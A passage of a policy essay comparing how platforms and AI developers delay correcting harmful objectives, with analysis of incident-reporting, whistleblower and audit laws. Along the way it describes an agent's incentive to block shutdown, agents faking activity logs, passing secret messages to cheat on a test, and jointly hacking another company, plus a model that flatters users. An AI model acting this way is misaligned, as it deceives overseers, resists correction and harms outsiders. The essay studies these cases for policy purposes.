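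Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered a difficulty that no platform has had, which is software that resists correction. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to change it or shut it down. Most goals give a system some reason not to. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task and 1 point for shutting down when someone presses a button. It gains 9 points by keeping people away from the button. One remedy they examined adds the missing points:

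score after a press = shutdown score + (expected score without a press − expected shutdown score)

The agent now expects 10 points either way, so it has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into agents it creates. None of the paper's designs met all the requirements Soares and colleagues had set.

At Facebook and Amazon, managers resisted changes, but the ranking weights themselves could not stop an engineer from editing them. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to an independent report described by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They were trying to steal the answers to a test, not to escape retraining, but false logs can still delay a company's discovery of a fault.

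### Selective evidence and hard problems

In nine of the twelve cases, the objective stayed in place for more than a year after the owner had evidence of harm. The sample is biased toward long delays because faults fixed within a week rarely become public. The cases still support the narrower premise that long delays happen at large, well-staffed companies. Even rare delays can matter, since a company that corrects 990 of every 1,000 harmful objectives within a week could still cause most of its harm through the other ten. But the cases don't justify predicting that AI developers will usually be late, because nobody knows how often owners are late.

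Some corrections were also hard to make. Uber needed a model with 43 predictors before it could account for risk, and developers still struggle to measure excessive praise. But technical difficulty cannot explain the delays at Facebook, Meituan and Amazon, which already had their own remedies. Facebook took 11 months to act, Meituan took 64, and Amazon has not acted after at least 49 months.

Self-interest does not explain all of the delays either. New York's taxi commission gained nothing from the flaw in its pay formula and still took 13 months to fix it. The cases better support a weaker premise, that delay grows when the people with the evidence cannot make the decision and the decision-makers have other priorities.

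A company's interest in a problem is also hard to separate from the problem's difficulty, because the company decides how many people work on it. A developer that assigned as many researchers to flattery as to coding might find flattery easier to measure.

### Whether AI developers are in the same position

In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes their warning that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The employees also complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks.

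The obvious reply is that AI developers have customers who can switch. A business that pays for a coding agent does not want one that fakes its test results, and several companies sell alternatives. This reply works for some harms better than others:

| Who bears the harm | Example from AI | Similar platform case | Likely effect of customers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who notice and dislike it | An agent that cheats on a coding task | YouTube's clickbait | Faster correction |
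| Customers who enjoy it | A flattering chatbot | Feeds that teenagers struggle to put down | Little pressure, or pressure against correction |
| Somebody else | Agents that hack another company | Amazon's pickers and Meituan's riders | Little pressure |

The hacking example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents found the message board that agents were using to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. An OpenAI customer who was happy with ChatGPT had no particular reason to leave because of it.

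AI developers have been more open than Facebook was in some respects. OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and it later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Irregular activity is weaker evidence than a finished study, so it would be unfair to count the whole period as a delay in correcting a known harm. The episode does suggest that an AI company, like a platform, can fail to act on warnings in time.

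### Speed, scale and rollbacks

The harm that a delay causes depends on two things:

harm from delay = harm per day × days of delay

If an AI system did 100 times as much harm per day as a feed, an AI system corrected in two days would do as much harm as a feed left uncorrected for 200. That ratio is invented, and nobody has measured a real one. After the Hugging Face attack, Andrew Rubin said that organisations no longer have time to "detect, investigate, and respond before the damage is done". He runs Illumio, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that OpenAI's researchers had deliberately turned off the models' safety guardrails for the test. Even so, hundreds of agents joined the attack without a person directing them, which has no parallel at Facebook or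 Amazon.

OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users, because it could replace the model for everybody at once. This suggests that AI developers may be able to correct a harmful objective faster than platforms have. But replacing a model this way requires an earlier version without the fault. It also cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, or undo an attack that has succeeded.

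Some writers reject the comparison with platforms or would draw a different lesson from it. Arvind Narayanan, who testified against Meta, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, society will have time to notice and fix faults, as it did with earlier technologies. Their argument is strongest for organisations that buy AI, such as hospitals and banks. It applies less to what happens inside AI companies, which can run hundreds of new agents in a test before any customer adopts them.

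Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the comparison is too comforting. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI much more capable than people could prevent them from correcting it, so its developers would have to get its goals right the first time. Every delay in the platform record ended, or could still end, with people changing the objective. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, we can learn little about the worst outcome from the length of those delays, and remedies that begin with an incident report would come too late. Their claim concerns systems that do not yet exist, so the platform cases cannot confirm or refute it.

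The objections support a narrower conclusion, that developers have good reason to act quickly when paying customers notice and dislike a fault, but less reason when the harm falls on outsiders, builds up slowly or comes from something customers enjoy. In those cases, evidence inside the company may not be enough to prompt a correction, and requirements imposed from outside could help if they shorten the right part of the delay.

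### Whistleblowers and outside access

Twenty-two months passed between Facebook's study of angry reactions in November 2019 and the first publication of the weights. The public learned of them only because Frances Haugen copied the documents. Protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders access to data could shorten such delays.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the person who reported every month, and must share reports and its responses with its directors at least once a quarter. At Facebook and Amazon, a quarterly report would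 at least have given the researchers' evidence to directors, who could act on it.

The protection is narrow, however. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The protection also excludes contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. Someone who leaked a study showing that a chatbot's flattery fed users' delusions would probably get no help from it, although California's older law covers any employee who reports illegal conduct. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it more.

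New York dropped whistleblower protection from its AI law, the RAISE Act, before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The European Union's general whistleblower directive gives an employer seven days to acknowledge an internal report and three months to respond.

It is too early to say whether SB 53's protection works, because California's attorney general does not have to publish the first anonymised summary of staff reports until 1 January 2027.

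Outside researchers' access to AI companies still depends largely on the companies' consent. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, which have 15 days to ask for changes to a request. SB 53 gives researchers no such right. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. Their report could therefore show what the agents did, but not when OpenAI knew enough to stop them.

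### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Meituan and Ele.me responded a day after *Renwu* exposed their deadlines, while Uber took about 20 months to cap its emergency prices. Incident-reporting laws are meant to make the time between exposure and response more predictable by requiring companies to tell an authority about the harm within days. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers assume that some faults will get through. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, argued that AI developers should likewise plan how to detect and respond to harm as well as prevent it.

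California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws with incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The main deadlines in California, New York and the EU are:

| Rule | Normal deadline | Urgent cases | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
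| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally in force, but with little practical effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No fixed number of days in the Act | In force |

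New York's 72-hour reporting period also starts sooner. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it can begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore cannot postpone its report by delaying a final conclusion, though it could still avoid looking for incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary, gives the start date.

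The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will probably apply to almost nothing before 2 December 2027. The duty is in Article 73, which falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026 in the amended Article 113. But shortly before that date, legislators delayed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, written before the change became law, lists incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems, which the deal postponed.

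The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on 24 July, nine days before the original start date. It cites practical reasons for the postponement, namely late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. But the postponement also leaves software that manages workers outside the reporting rules for another 16 months.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, according to the law firm Freshfields. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

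SB 53 has had one prominent test, the Hugging Face attack, and no report was due. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency services office, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The faked logs look relevant to that category, but the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The office defended the result by saying that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable.

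Most of the harms in the platform record would have fallen outside the law too. A picker's back injury develops over months of lifting, and no single incident at Amazon injures 50 people. The EU's definition is broader and includes one death or serious harm to one person's health. Once it applies to software that manages workers, a serious injury could be reportable, but the employer and the software's provider might dispute that the software caused it, as Amazon disputes that speed causes injuries.

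In California, a report does not oblige a company to correct its objective. The state keeps the reports out of public records, so they create no pressure from the press, and LawAI finds that the emergency services office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 18 hours' revenue for even the smallest company the law counts as a large developer. Under Article 73, by contrast, the provider must investigate without delay and take corrective action, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect the investigation. This should not delay a rollback much, since a company can send a short notice first.

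Software security offers some evidence that a deadline for the repair itself can work. The Zero Day Initiative gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw, and the median repair time has been within that limit every year since 2016. None of the AI laws sets a deadline in days for correcting an objective.

### Thresholds set in advance

In several cases, the longest wait came after the first response. Before launching a system, a company could decide what result would be unacceptable, who must then act and how soon. For example, Facebook could have decided in January 2018 that a named executive would have 90 days to lower the weight on comments if surveys showed that users thought their feeds were getting worse. Facebook got those results that summer, so the change would have been due by the end of the year. Facebook actually made the change for political posts worldwide in July 2022.

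SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they will do when a model reaches one. They must follow the framework or face a fine. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company that is close to a threshold could raise it. The RAISE Act has similar rules and will also require large developers to name three contacts. These contacts will answer the state's questions, but the law does not give them power to stop a model.

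In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026), and Axios reported that it also delayed the release. This shows a threshold can lead a company to stop valuable work, but the threshold may not have been the only cause. The Hugging Face attack had become public only weeks earlier, and OpenAI was already reviewing its safety practices.

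The threshold also measured what Astra could do, not what OpenAI had rewarded it for. OpenAI could add a constraint such as stronger security without changing the training. A threshold would speed up correction only if it covered a behaviour, such as how often a model cheats or flatters, and required someone to change the reward. OpenAI's promise to block releases over such behaviour comes close, but it sets no deadline for correcting models already in use.

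A company that sets a threshold early faces Collingridge's dilemma again, because it has to choose the threshold before it knows which harms will matter. Facebook could hardly have set one for angry reactions in 2016. A general measure, such as whether users say the product has become worse, may be more useful because it can detect a harm that nobody predicted.

### Audits after the correction

An audit can check whether a correction worked and whether the company has kept it. Meta's settlement with the states includes an independent auditor, but no law in California or New York requires AI developers to hire one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, recommended independent assessment. A draft of SB 53 analysed for the California Assembly would have required yearly audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Legislators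 removed the requirement before passing the law, and New York removed a similar one from the RAISE Act.

California has since moved back towards audits. It has enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory outside testing during training and after release, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and a harmful objective would still need to be corrected after a shutdown.

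An auditor who only tests a model's behaviour cannot tell whether the developer changed the reward or added an instruction to behave better. SB 53 requires developers to publish each new model's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments, among other things, but not what they rewarded the model for. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document what a model is "designed to optimise for", and the AI Office can request this documentation. If the entries are specific enough, comparing them from one version to the next would give outsiders the date when the objective changed, which they have lacked in almost every case so far.
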